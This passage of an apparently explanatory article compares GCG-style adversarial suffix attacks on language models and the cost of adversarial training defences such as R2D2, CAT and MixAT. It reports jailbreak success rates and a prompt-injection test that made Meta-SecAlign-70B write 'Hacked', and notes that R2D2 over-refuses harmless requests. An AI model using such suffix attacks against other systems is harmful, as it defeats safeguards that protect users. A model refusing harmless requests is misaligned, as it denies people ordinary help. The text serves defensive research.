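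Since a loss can't be negative, the lowest possible average loss on Qwen-2.5-7B is between 0 and about 0.04. GCG stopped at 7.62 and the best published method at about 4.0, although a nearly perfect suffix existed and was easy to describe. A high loss after a GCG run is therefore very weak evidence that a model is robust.

The comparison also disadvantages some methods more than others. Nine of the 33 methods have components designed for attacks on refusals, and most of the nine were run without them. For example, PGD normally gives the first target token five times the weight of the others. The REINFORCE version of GCG normally uses a judge model's scores as its reward. In the random-target test, its reward is instead the share of target tokens that sampled responses match, which is almost always zero at first. Its average loss in this test is about 16, but this is weak evidence of how well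 it works with a judge.

The suffixes can contain any tokens, including combinations that nobody could type, and the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original text. The ranking may therefore not hold for word substitution, where each position has only a few options.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking carries over to other suffix attacks. The researchers also tried the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The attack had to make the model write "Hacked" instead of following the user's request. The best tuned published method succeeded on 82% of 50 requests. The best AI-designed methods succeeded on all 50, although the agents had developed them only on random targets and much smaller models.

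### What a search costs inside training

A standard GCG run of 500 steps takes about 257,000 forward and backward passes. A ten-step gradient attack on the embeddings needs ten of each, or 20 in total. For a modest training set of 1,000 prompts, with five passes through the data, the totals are:

| Inner search | Passes per attacked prompt | Passes for the whole training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 257,000 | 1.3 billion |
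| Gradient attack, ten steps | 20 | 100,000 |

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt for a model with seven billion parameters on one A100, a processor common in AI research. At that rate, the 5,000 searches would take almost 1,700 hours of processor time. A large company could afford this for one small model, but not for far more prompts and a model ten times the size.

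To reduce the computation, Mazeika and colleagues developed R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which keeps a pool of 180 prompts with their current suffixes instead of starting each search from scratch. For each update of the model, it picks eight of them at random, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps, and trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100s.

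Over the whole training, R2D2 attacks 4,000 prompts with five GCG steps each, which takes about 10.3 million passes. Full GCG runs would have taken about a billion. R2D2 needs fewer passes because it reuses old suffixes, which are still useful because the model changes only a little between updates. But the attacker is weak because, counting the resets, the 20,000 steps are spread over about 500 suffixes, an average of 40 steps each.

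*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports that training on embedding perturbations needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. This figure assumes that R2D2 uses 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, as in its code repository. The reduction is much smaller, though still large, with the 500 updates and eight prompts described in *HarmBench*. R2D2's searches then take 44 times as many passes as the entire training with CAT, the less compute-intensive of the first paper's two methods, and 19 times as many as with the other.

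### Robustness bought at each price

R2D2 works well against the attack it trains on. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. It was less effective against attacks that rephrase the request in natural language. *MixAT* later compared several kinds of training on the same model, Zephyr-7B, with these results in percent:

| Training | Search during training | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
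|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | GCG | 0.0 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| CAT | embeddings | 5.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| MixAT | paraphrases and embeddings | 12.5 | 15.0 | 97.5 |
| MixAT with GCG | all three | 2.5 | 7.5 | 92.5 |

MixAT first rewrites a request with ready-made persuasion strategies, which take little compute, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The small ball of perturbations is more useful there because the text is already adversarial. Training with GCG suffixes as well took eight times as much compute and lowered the share of requests on which any attack succeeded from 15% to 7.5%. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test had 40 requests and that the difference is only three requests.

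R2D2 blocked GCG completely but did poorly overall, so variety in the training attacks seems to matter more here than the quality of a single search. R2D2 also refused most harmless requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* attributes this to its training data, in which most commands are harmful. For example, R2D2 refuses "Tell me a story" but answers "Could you please tell me a story?"

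Developers can also reduce the compute used in adversarial training by training on shorter suffixes. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models on GCG suffixes of 20 tokens. This reduced the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. For a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, they also prove a bound on the error under attack that depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training. If an attacker makes suffixes four times as long, the defender only has to double the training length to keep this ratio constant. Shorter suffixes reduce the memory and time needed for each pass, but GCG still has to test hundreds of candidates at every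 step.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, still consider adversarial training on token-level attacks infeasible for modern language models. Training on gradient attacks that perturb a model's internal vectors takes less computation, but they estimate that eight attack steps still account for about two thirds of the total. To reduce this, they run the attack on a copy of the model without the quarter of its feed-forward units that matter least for the loss, then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. Together with a method that trains only a tiny share of the parameters, this saves 29.6% of the computation per training step but moderately reduces robustness.

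Taking fewer attack steps saves more computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports a small test that replaced the usual ten steps with one larger step, cutting the attack from 20 passes to two. On Gemma 2B, one-step training lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten-step training, but the model lost slightly more of its general ability.
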